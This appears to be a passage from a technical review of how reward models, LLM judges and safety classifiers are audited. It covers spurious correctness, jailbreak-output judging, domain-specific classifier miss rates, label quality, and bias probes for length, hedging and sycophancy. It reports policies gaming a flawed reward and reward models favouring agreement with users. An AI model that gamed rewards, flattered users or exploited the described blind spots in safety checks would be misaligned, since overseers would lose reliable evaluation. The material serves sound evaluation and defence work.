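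Lai and colleagues measured how often a judge gives the right verdict for the wrong reasons, which they call *spurious correctness*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each labelled pair, picked out the decisive reasons, and checked whether the judge's explanation included them. The *fidelity score* is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons are right.

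A judge's reasons might matter even when its verdicts are correct. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored within one point of each other on three benchmarks. But RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 37% to 62% of its correct verdicts, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train the same chatbot. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. The chatbot kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B.

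Across seven judges, the correlation with the trained chatbot's performance was only 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for the fidelity score. These figures overstate the contrast, largely because of one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores of the other six judges give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. An auditor would still want to catch RRM-32B, and could not have done so from its accuracy.

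An intervention gives better evidence than these correlations. Lai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter judge by rewarding correct verdicts regardless of the reasons given. Its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its rate of spurious correctness rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. They rewarded a second copy only when both the verdict and the reasons were right. A chatbot trained with the second judge averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4 for one trained with the first. With 8-billion-parameter judges, the averages were 59.7 and 57.6.

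The method works only for judges, since conventional reward models give no reasons, and it checks only the reasons that a judge states.

### Safety judges under attack

Researchers who test a chatbot's defences use LLM judges to decide whether an attack has produced a harmful response. These judges agree well with people on ordinary harmful and harmless responses, which developers usually use to validate them. But attacks can also produce garbled text, half-refusals and mixtures of the two. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how well the judges' verdicts match human labels on such outputs.

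The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and ran five kinds of attack on four chatbots. People then rated 6,642 of the outputs that one judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. The scale ran from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance, and 3 or higher counted as harmful. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of these outputs as harmful, or about 22%, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and non-harmful outputs.

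The researchers tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges did little better than that. On plain requests to one chatbot, a judge built for HarmBench was right as little as 45% of the time. Moving the threshold would not have helped. For one judge, the chance that a random harmful output scored higher than a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

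The title exaggerates what the data show, because every output in the sample had already fooled or convinced one judge. The sample leaves out plain refusals, which make up most of an attack's results and which any judge should recognise. Suppose an attack produces 900 obvious refusals and 100 doubtful outputs, and a judge correctly classifies 99% of the refusals and 55% of the doubtful outputs. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, so a judge can show high agreement in validation and still perform near chance on hard cases.

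The hard cases matter most for published results, since researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs. One attack in the study tries up to 10,000 variants of a request, each with random character changes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless output in 1,000 would almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless outputs. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that people confirmed. In one comparison, this correction moved the random-change attack from the highest success rate to the lowest.

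That correction is crude. If people confirm 22% of flags and an attack has ten flagged outputs for one request, the chance that at least one is truly harmful is about 92%, assuming independence, so multiplying by 22% would be far too severe. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request before declaring success. The correction also ignores harmful outputs that the judge missed, because nobody labelled the unflagged ones.

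### Safety classifiers by subject and by stage

A benchmark can show which subjects safety classifiers miss. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 classifiers on more than 100,000 texts in eight domains, from social media to law. They used an LLM to extract more than 1,000 specific rules from over 150 published policies, such as companies' codes of conduct and guidance from bar associations. A second LLM, with weak safety training, wrote texts that broke each rule. They then had each unsafe text edited as little as possible to make a safe version.

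The table gives the share of unsafe texts that five of the classifiers missed:

| Classifier | Private messaging | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 18% | 14% | 26% | 16% | 45% | 10% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 15% | 23% | 36% | 35% | 50% | 14% |
| LlamaGuard 4 (Meta) | 45% | 39% | 34% | 77% | 71% | 24% |
| OmniMod (OpenAI) | 85% | 91% | 95% | 96% | over 99% | 53% |
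| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 87% | 100% | over 99% | 98% | over 99% | 98% |

A classifier can work as designed and still have a high miss rate here. Kang and colleagues ran each one with its default settings, and a moderation service built to find hate speech or violence can't be expected to flag an improper legal bill. Its buyer might still assume that "content safety" covers such things.

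False alarms also varied by domain. On social media, the classifiers' average precision was 0.70 and their average recall, the share of unsafe texts caught, was 0.48. Since the benchmark has equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, those averages imply that the classifiers flagged roughly 20% of safe texts. Granite Guardian's published scores imply that it flagged about 4% of safe finance texts but nearly half of safe private messages. These are estimates, because the published figures average over many kinds of risk.

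Kang and colleagues rank the classifiers mainly by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. F1 can make a useless classifier look good. On a balanced test set, flagging every text gives an F1 of 0.67, which none of the 19 classifiers reached in the code domain, and flagging by coin toss gives 0.50. Meta's one-billion-parameter LlamaGuard 3 had a higher average F1 than the eight-billion version, 0.485 against 0.423, and Kang and colleagues conclude that size does not guarantee better moderation. But in nearly every domain, the smaller model's scores are almost exactly what a coin toss would give. Although the larger model missed more harmful texts, its flags were much more informative in some domains.

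*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides its test by stage instead of subject, testing 18 classifiers separately on the prompt, the reasoning and the final response in each of 5,000 examples. A chatbot that writes out its reasoning may work out in detail how to fulfil a request and then refuse it. The average F1 was 0.76 for prompts, 0.71 for responses and 0.66 for reasoning.

The best classifier for prompts, PolyGuard-8B (unrelated to Kang and colleagues' benchmark), missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and raised false alarms on 9.1% of safe ones. The best classifier for reasoning, Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B, had 13.7% misses and 15.8% false alarms. Three of the classifiers also explain their verdicts. Wu and colleagues measured the word overlap between these explanations and the passages that justified the correct label, and it never exceeded 15%. This is weaker evidence of wrong reasons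 than Lai and colleagues' test, because an explanation that gives the right reason in different words also lowers the overlap.

The two benchmarks give conflicting results for some classifiers. Google's ShieldGemma models raised far too many false alarms in *TRACE*, but in *POLY-GUARD* the smaller ShieldGemma caught at most about 5% of unsafe texts in any domain except code and cybersecurity. The benchmarks use different texts, and ShieldGemma's developers trained it to detect only four kinds of harm. The results may also depend on the policy wording and threshold each team used. An auditor who reads that a classifier "overflags" therefore needs to know how the testers ran it.

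### Who checks the labels when AI models supply them

AI models supplied at least some of the labels in most of these benchmarks. Two LLMs labelled the factuality responses in RewardBench 2, and three voted on each text in *TRACE*. *POLY-GUARD* labels a text unsafe if an LLM was instructed to break a rule when writing it, so the label is wrong if the LLM failed to do so. The safe versions may also be mislabelled, because the editing instructions asked for minimal changes and allowed sensitive content to remain. Some flags counted as false alarms may therefore be correct.

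The usual defence is that two models have to agree on each label and people check a sample. Requiring agreement removes most errors if the models make mistakes independently. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of true-or-false questions. Both are wrong on 1% and both are right on 81%, so after discarding the disagreements, only 1.2% of the remaining labels are wrong. But if they share many mistakes and are both wrong on 6% of the questions, 6.5% of the remaining labels are wrong. Discarding disagreements also removes many of the hardest questions.

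Judges share mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they were nearly unanimous about some kinds of request but still disagreed with people. When all the other judges got an output wrong, three of the four judges were each right only 17% to 30% of the time, compared with 51% to 59% overall. These were specialised safety judges working on unusually difficult material, so strong general models checking facts may share fewer mistakes. They probably still share some, because they learn from much of the same text.

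Human checks vary in size. Lai and colleagues had people review 53 of Gemini 3 Pro's decisions about whether a judge's reasons were sound. Agreement, measured by F1, was 0.90, with an uncertainty of roughly 8 points either way because the sample was so small. For CARB, three people reviewed 200 items per culture and agreed more than 80% of the time. Wu and colleagues had people relabel 1,000 items. Agreement was 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If about half the items are unsafe, that means agreement on about 92% of all items. The remaining 8% is nearly as large as the best classifier's error rates on prompts, so some of the classifier's apparent errors could be errors in the labels.

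Random labelling mistakes pull all scores towards chance but tend to leave the order of good and bad scorers intact. Mistakes that a scorer shares with the labelling model can change the order, because the scorer gains points for them. This is a particular concern when the labelling model, or a closely related one, is also being scored. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons in *R-Align*, decided which judges' reasons matched them, and had the lowest rate of spurious correctness on all three benchmarks. GPT-4o helped to check CARB's labels, appears in its ranking, and graded two of the three tests used to show that Zhang and colleagues' benchmark predicts training results. In *TRACE*, one of the three labelling models belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family, and the best classifiers also came from Qwen models. The results may still be right, and Gemini 3 Pro may really give the soundest reasons,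 but the scores can't separate sound reasoning from similarity to the labelling model.

A better defence is to compare the benchmark with results that don't depend on an AI model's opinion. In RewardBench 2, the Factuality labels depend most on AI, yet scores in that domain best predicted best-of-16 results, most of which came from tests with fixed answers or programs that check the output. If the labels mostly reflected biases shared by two LLMs, those scores should not have predicted which reward models would pick correct answers to maths problems. This shows that the labels as a whole carry real information, though any individual label could still be wrong. Safety benchmarks have no equivalent check, so someone other than the models under test has to judge whether a request breaks the policy.

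## Changing one attribute at a time: reward models

A bias probe takes a response, changes one attribute that shouldn't matter, such as its length, and measures how much the score moves. Reward models suit this method well because their scores barely vary from run to run.

### How to build a bias probe

The auditor first chooses an attribute and decides how it ought to affect the score, if at all. Some attributes are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers. Flattery and vagueness are harder to measure because a person or a language model has to recognise them.

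The auditor then needs two versions of a response that differ only in the chosen attribute. A program can write some of these pairs, for example by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. For most attributes, auditors ask a language model to rewrite the response, changing only that attribute.

Language models often change other things anyway, so the auditor has to check that the quality is the same and that no other attribute has shifted. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models trained on harmful preferences, includes such a check. In its two harmful training sets, the preferred and rejected responses differed by less than 10% in average length. Its control set failed the check. The preferred responses averaged 138 tokens (words or parts of words) and the rejected ones 107, and 41% of the preferred responses contained an exclamation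 mark, while none of the rejected ones did. A model trained on that set could have learned to reward length or exclamation marks.

Next, the auditor scores both versions under the same prompt, so that the prompt's free constant cancels. To judge whether the gap between the two scores is large, the auditor compares it with the model's usual gaps. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that the average gap between right and wrong responses in RewardBench 2 was 2.8 points for one reward model and 10.7 for another, so a one-point bias would matter much more in the first model.

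The last step is to test whether the average change could be due to chance. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs few assumptions. If an edit has no real effect, a fall in a pair's result is as likely as an equal rise. The auditor can therefore flip the sign of each change at random, recalculate the test statistic, and repeat this B times. If c of these rounds give a result at least as large as the real one, then

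p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

With 4 such rounds out of 999, p is 0.005. Even ten pairs can be convincing if the score falls in all of them, since random signs would produce that result only once in 1,024 tries. But with thousands of pairs, even a trivial bias passes the test, so Zang and colleagues also report an effect size, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

### A correct answer in two lengths

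Suppose a question asks how much money a baker has left after selling 12 loaves at £3 each and spending £10 on flour. The auditor prepares three answers:

- **Short and correct:** 12 × 3 = 36, and 36 − 10 = 26, so £26 is left.
- **Long and correct:** the same calculation, with several sentences explaining each step.
- **Wrong:** 12 × 3 = 36, and 36 + 10 = 46, so £46 is left.

If the reward model scores them 2.1, 0.9 and 1.4, the extra explanation lowers the correct answer's score by 1.2 points. The wrong answer scores 0.7 below the short correct answer but 0.5 above the long one, so the bias is large enough to make the model rank a wrong answer above a correct one.

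Fein and colleagues ran this test on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They had a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem. The same model rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times as long. The original correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the lengthened correct ones 477.

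| Reward model | Short correct answer beats wrong one | Long correct answer beats wrong one | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The oldest model, DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length. Its 83.7% therefore reflects a preference for long answers rather than skill at maths. The four newer models are biased towards short answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that the developers overcorrected.

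Ranking a wrong answer above a correct one is an error, even if many people would also prefer the short answers. Some of the low scores would be justified, though, if the small model introduced new mistakes while padding its solutions.

An auditor who looked only at ordinary responses would have got a different impression, because the scores of all five models rose with length across the responses in RewardBench 2, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. Longer responses may be better on average, or the prompts that call for them may attract higher scores. The direction of the bias also varies between kinds of reward model. *CoLD* (2025) found that models that score each step of a maths solution separately favoured longer steps even when the meaning was the same.

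### Hedging, position, agreement and style

To test hedging, Fein and colleagues used questions from four test sets to compare direct answers such as "The answer is 26" with hedged ones such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 26". They argue that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model.

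Hedging rarely helped wrong answers either. On school maths, the Llama-based Skywork model scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer stated directly only 0.7% of the time. The Allen Institute's model was an exception on one set of general-knowledge questions, where it scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time. A policy trained with most of these reward models would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

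To test position, Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between A, B, C and D in the question. They compared answers only within each version of the question, so the free constants cancelled. They report that position shifted accuracy by 2 to 28%. These figures are roughly standard deviations across the four positions, so the gap between the best and worst positions is larger. For DeBERTa on school maths, the standard deviation was 27.7 points, so the best and worst positions differed by at least 47 points. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first.

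To test for agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues used only questions on which the reward model already ranked the right answer first, then added a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favored it from 24% of the time (the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based Skywork model) to 63% (DeBERTa).

DeBERTa's figure probably overstates its deference. When the user suggested the right answer, which DeBERTa had already ranked first, it kept that answer first only 60% of the time, so almost any added sentence might change its rankings. The Allen Institute's model is a clearer case, since it favored the user's answer 99.6% of the time when the user was right and 58% when the user was wrong. Fein and colleagues reduced the length, hedging and position biases by editing the models' internal activations, but this did not work well for the bias toward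 agreeing with the user.

They also looked for a bias towards particular models' writing styles. For each of 4,800 responses, they compared the probability that one language model gave the text with the median probability from nine others. A relatively high probability means that the text resembles that model's own writing. The correlations with the reward models' scores averaged only about 0.1 in strength, though some pairings reached 0.2 to 0.4. This evidence is weaker than that from the other tests because nobody rewrote a response in a different style. A correlation could arise without bias if one language model writes better answers than the rest, since text that resembles its writing would then deserve higher scores.

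### Comparing reward models with people

For attributes such as jargon, there may be no wrong answer to test a reward model against, so *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used people's choices as the standard. It covered length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one version of each answer with more of the attribute and one with less, and three people chose between them. Four reward models, all trained on an earlier Skywork collection, scored the same pairs.

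For each attribute, *skew* is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the attribute wins, and *miscalibration* is the share in which the reward model's choice differs from that of the majority of people. The reward models picked the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people picked it 33.7% of the time. They picked the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They picked the vaguer version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did.

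Measuring only skew can hide disagreement. The reward models favored flattering answers about as often as people did, but disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the pairs because they favored flattery in different conversations.

Some of that disagreement arises because people disagree with each other. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 71.9% for length, counting a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. That implies that only about 16% of the votes on length were unanimous. When votes are this split, even an ideal reward model would often disagree with the majority. The votes on vagueness were more consistent, but the paper's authors cast them because the questions required expert knowledge.

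The training data partly explains these biases. In a sample of 2,500 preference pairs, when only one response was formatted as a list, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Mild imbalances like these can become strong biases in reward models. Across the five attributes, having more of the attribute had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices on the rewritten pairs and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the same amplification for length and notes that style biases have persisted since the earliest reward models.

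Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models. They took preference pairs in which neither response had the attribute, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and trained the models to keep preferring the other one. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together brought the models closer to people:

| Attribute | Skew before retraining | Skew after retraining | People |
|---|---|---|---|
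| Length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | about 23% | 20.9% |

The skew towards vagueness fell from about 61% to 38.5%. Accuracy on the first RewardBench fell by about 0.9%, so the models had not become much worse at ranking answers in general.

### A significance test in place of an accuracy score

A reward model can also fail when the style of both responses changes together. Zang and colleagues audited 26 models for this failure using ten kinds of edit. Five change the prompt: emphasis marks, odd spacing around punctuation, a random username, a random web link and typos. The other five change the responses: synonyms, extra length, structured formatting, translation, and translation combined with formatting.

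The audit measures the confidence that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the better response, before and after the edit. Suppose an edit shrinks the gap between two responses' scores from 2 to 0.5. The model still ranks them correctly, so its accuracy doesn't change, but its confidence falls from 88% to 62%. The sign-flipping test then checks whether such falls are systematic.

Testing 26 models on ten edits requires 260 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 13 of them would look significant even if no edit had any effect. Zang and colleagues therefore use a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which adjusts the threshold to limit the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

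On chat examples, translation significantly reduced the confidence of 22 models, synonyms did so for 20, and a random web link after the prompt did so for 13. Making the responses longer affected only four. This is consistent with the length bias that Fein and colleagues found, since a model can penalise long answers against short ones and still rank two long answers correctly. The models were much more stable on maths and code than on chat and safety.

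Zang and colleagues conclude that the models may rely on particular words more than on meaning. That may be true, but automatic synonyms can make a good answer clumsy or slightly wrong, and lower confidence is then reasonable. A translated answer tests how well the model knows the other language. The web link is better evidence of a flaw because it leaves both responses unchanged.

Effect sizes are also hard to compare across models. If the gap between two responses' scores falls from 10.7 to 9.7, a model's confidence in the higher-scoring response stays near 100%, but a fall from 2.8 to 1.8 lowers it from 94% to 86%. Dividing by the standard deviation only partly corrects for this, because when a model's gaps are mostly large, almost all the change in its confidence comes from the few pairs with small gaps.

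To test whether the audit results matter for training, Zang and colleagues took five reward models with large effects and five with small ones. With each one, they trained two chatbots, one on ordinary data and one on data containing the same kinds of edit as the audit. GPT-5 then judged which of the two gave better answers. The larger a reward model's effect in the audit, the worse the chatbot trained on edited data did, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The sample is small, and choosing models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation more likely.

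### When a rewrite changes more than one thing

The main technical objection to bias probes is that a rewrite rarely changes only one attribute. A language model asked to make a film review more positive may also correct its spelling, and the reward model's score may change because of the spelling.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed rewriting each text twice. The language model changes the attribute, then changes it back, and the auditor compares the two rewrites with each other instead of comparing the first with the original. If the language model corrects spelling every time, both rewrites have correct spelling, so spelling doesn't affect the comparison.

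They tested this on an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that began with one. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the errors, without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the text again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Over the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate grew worse as they added more errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

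The proof that this works assumes that the language model's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they affect the score separately from the attribute under test. The first assumption may not hold for length, because a model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop a caveat when it shortens one.

Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length when they used double rewriting than when they compared naturally long and short responses. They suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used double rewriting but still found a preference for length that people didn't share. Fein and colleagues compared an original short solution with a rewritten long one, so rewriting itself could account for part of the gap. Their hedging test avoids this problem because it adds a fixed phrase.

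Auditors should also read the instructions and the pairs. The appendix to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* prints an instruction to remove flattery where the one for removing list formatting should be. This may only be a copying mistake, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the structure pairs don't isolate structure.

Another reply to the objection is to avoid rewriting and use real responses. *BiasReducer* (2026) selects pairs from a large collection of human votes in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted response. The responses in each pair also differ in many other ways, so a wrong ranking doesn't prove that length caused the error.

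### When people share the preference

The other objection is that some of these biases match what people want. Readers often find a list easier to use. In the data from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models chose structured answers about as often as people did, and their miscalibration was lowest for structure. Calling that preference a bias would be a mistake if the goal is to predict what people choose.

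Some preferences also track quality. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, studied a scorer that predicts whether a maths solution is correct. Its average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of solutions to 0.13 for the longest, but accuracy fell almost as much, from 0.92 to 0.14. Most of the apparent length penalty therefore reflected lower accuracy. They then compared solutions to the same problem that were all correct or all incorrect. Longer solutions still scored lower (correlation −0.43), which is a bias.

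People's choices can be a poor standard for judging a reward model, because a model that favors flattery as much as people do may have accurately learned their weakness for it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's views. It adds that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, which checking their agreement with one another will not reveal.

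A developer can instead write down a standard, but the preference labels may not follow it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences from Google's Gemma, which had been told to follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted model gave sycophancy a positive weight. An auditor can call this an error without asking what people like, because it contradicts the developer's rule.

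### How correcting one bias can create another

A correction that is too strong reverses the bias. Li and colleagues showed this by training a policy with their scorer as the reward. They subtracted a length correction from each score and varied its strength, measured as the spread of the correction relative to the gap between correct and incorrect solutions. Before training, the policy solved 21.2% of problems in a competition maths test.

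| Strength of correction | Change in response length | Problems solved at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +13% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +34% | 16.2% |

The policy earned reward by writing less when there was no correction, and by writing more under the strongest correction. The right strength is hard to find because no single correction fits every response. In a closely related version, the corrected scores still fell with length among correct solutions but rose with length among incorrect ones. Li and colleagues made training stable by converting the corrected score to a pass or a fail, so that a policy gained nothing by raising its score further above the cutoff.

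Retraining can also overcorrect, especially if the added attribute always appears in the losing response, as it did in the pairs Bharadwaj and colleagues created. A model can learn from such pairs that lists or friendly remarks are bad in themselves. After retraining, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, two attributes the models had not favoured more than people did. Each attribute was tested on only 100 questions, so both rises could be due to chance.

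A correction can also look successful because the auditor measured it wrongly. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, re-examined a published correction for length on five reward models. When they pooled all prompts, the correction cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy learns by comparing responses to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four strongest models penalised length after the correction. For three of them, this penalty was stronger than their original bias for or against length.

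Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chatbot with a Skywork reward model, subtracting up to 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Reward models already penalise hedges, so dropping them is an easy way to shorten answers. Shorter answers may also leave less room to work out a fact, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy.

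Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from these failures, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response in the set. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test results, but different starting policies. Training succeeds in some cases and makes the policy worse in others, because each policy later produces responses that the test set doesn't represent.

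They also reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out a new bias. They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N or a short training run with at least two different policies, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the responses along with their correctness. This can reveal a new bias only in the attributes the auditor thought to measure.

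## Changing one attribute at a time: judges and safety classifiers

Auditors can also use bias probes on LLM judges and safety classifiers, with different edits and measurements. A judge's input includes its instructions and one or more answers, so an auditor can reorder the answers or add information about them without editing the answers. When the judge picks a winner, the auditor counts how often an edit changes the pick. Many safety classifiers return only a label, so the auditor counts how often the label changes.

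### Twelve edits to a judge's input

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how an auditor might bias a judge toward a wrong answer. In its example, the judge compares an answer stating that 0.9 is greater than 0.11 with one stating the opposite. The auditor could lengthen the wrong answer, add bold headings to it, or have it cite an invented reference book. The auditor could also leave both answers unchanged and tell the judge that 90% of people prefer the wrong one.

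JudgeBiasBench, the test set by Zhou and colleagues, covers 12 biases. For seven style biases, a language model removed the attribute from the better response and added it to the worse one. Two tests change the text around the responses, one swaps their order, and two add a statement of gender or race to the start of the better response. Zhou and colleagues began with 500 human-labelled pairs per bias. They discarded rewritten pairs if a stronger model's choice no longer matched the human label, leaving 291 to 500 pairs per bias.

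Their main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

BSR = (verdicts that were right before the edit and wrong after it) / (verdicts that were right before the edit)

They tested 11 LLM judges and seven reward models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the flip rates for six of the judges:

| Judge | Accuracy before edits | Length | Formatting | Cited authority | Majority opinion | Order | All 12 biases |
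|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 3.1% | 19.5% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.4% | 13.0% | 12.2% | 5.8% | 22.6% | 25.4% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 41.2% | 22.4% | 12.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 28.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% | 35.2% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66.1% | 51.2% | 53.2% | 62.5% | 25.2% | 30.8% | 42.4% |

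Prometheus, the worst of the 18, was trained specifically for judging. Accuracy doesn't reliably predict robustness. Two of the reward models, a Skywork model and one from the Allen Institute, were each right on about 83% of unedited pairs, but their flip rates were 11.4% and 23.3%.

The flip rate also counts verdicts that change because the judge is unstable on close pairs. An unstable judge's verdicts flip in both directions, while a biased judge's flip mostly towards the response with the added attribute. The Skywork model lost 288 correct verdicts after the edits but gained 243, a net loss of 1.5 percentage points that could be due to chance. The Allen Institute's model lost 588 and gained 161, a net loss of 14.2 points. The two models differ more in net loss than in flip rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's net loss was only 2 points. These totals pool all the biases, so effects in opposite directions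 could partly cancel.

The gender and race results are harder to interpret. Stating a gender at the start of the better response flipped 15% to 35% of the reward models' correct choices, and stating a race flipped 18% to 55%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to discriminatory associations. But chatbots don't normally begin an answer by stating their race, and the models may penalise any irrelevant opening. An auditor could check by starting the better response with an equally irrelevant remark, such as one about the weather.

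### Does the first answer still win?

Position bias is one of the oldest known flaws in LLM judges, and the findings of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on whether it persists. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of identical answers. The first answer's share of wins exceeded the second's by at most 0.04, and Soumik calls position bias negligible. In JudgeBiasBench, moving the better response from first to second place flipped 8% to 53% of correct verdicts.

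The tests measure different things. Soumik's judges could declare a tie, which is an easy choice when the answers are identical. Order can still decide the winner when two answers differ but the judge rates them nearly equal. When Soumik ran Claude Sonnet 4 on real pairs in both orders and counted any disagreement between the two verdicts as a tie, 32.8% of the pairs ended as ties. Some of those may be pairs that the judge rated as ties in both orders.

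JudgeBiasBench always starts with the better response first, so a judge that favours the second response would look robust. An auditor should use pairs with a known better response and report accuracy separately for each order.

### Length, layout and the judge's own writing

Soumik also tested the judges on pairs with equivalent content, where any consistent preference is a bias. Four of the five strongly preferred answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose. They scored between +0.40 and +0.76 on a scale where +1 means always choosing markdown and −1 means always choosing plain prose. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. Two people given 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges. The human sample is tiny, but the gap is large for most of the four judges.

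Length had no consistent effect across the five judges. When one answer was about 2.8 times as long but added no facts, Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models preferred it, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44. GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer. All five usually chose a complete answer over one cut to 40% of its length.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing, is harder to isolate. A judge that picks its own answer over another model's may do so because that answer is better. Soumik found that preferences between Gemini and Claude answers varied and did not consistently favour the judge's own model family. A cleaner test would use questions with known answers and compare how often the judge accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts equally wrong answers from other models. Hiding the models' names is not enough,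 because a judge may favour familiar phrasing without knowing whose it is.

### Which corrections work

Soumik compared several ways of correcting judges without retraining them. The most successful on ordinary questions combined a list of criteria with step-by-step reasoning, ran the prompt twice with the answers swapped, and declared a tie if the two verdicts differed. The table shows agreement with human labels on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot questions, and on about 200 from LLMBar, where the worse answer is designed to look attractive:

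| Judge | MT-Bench: plain prompt | MT-Bench: step by step | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: plain prompt | LLMBar: step by step | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
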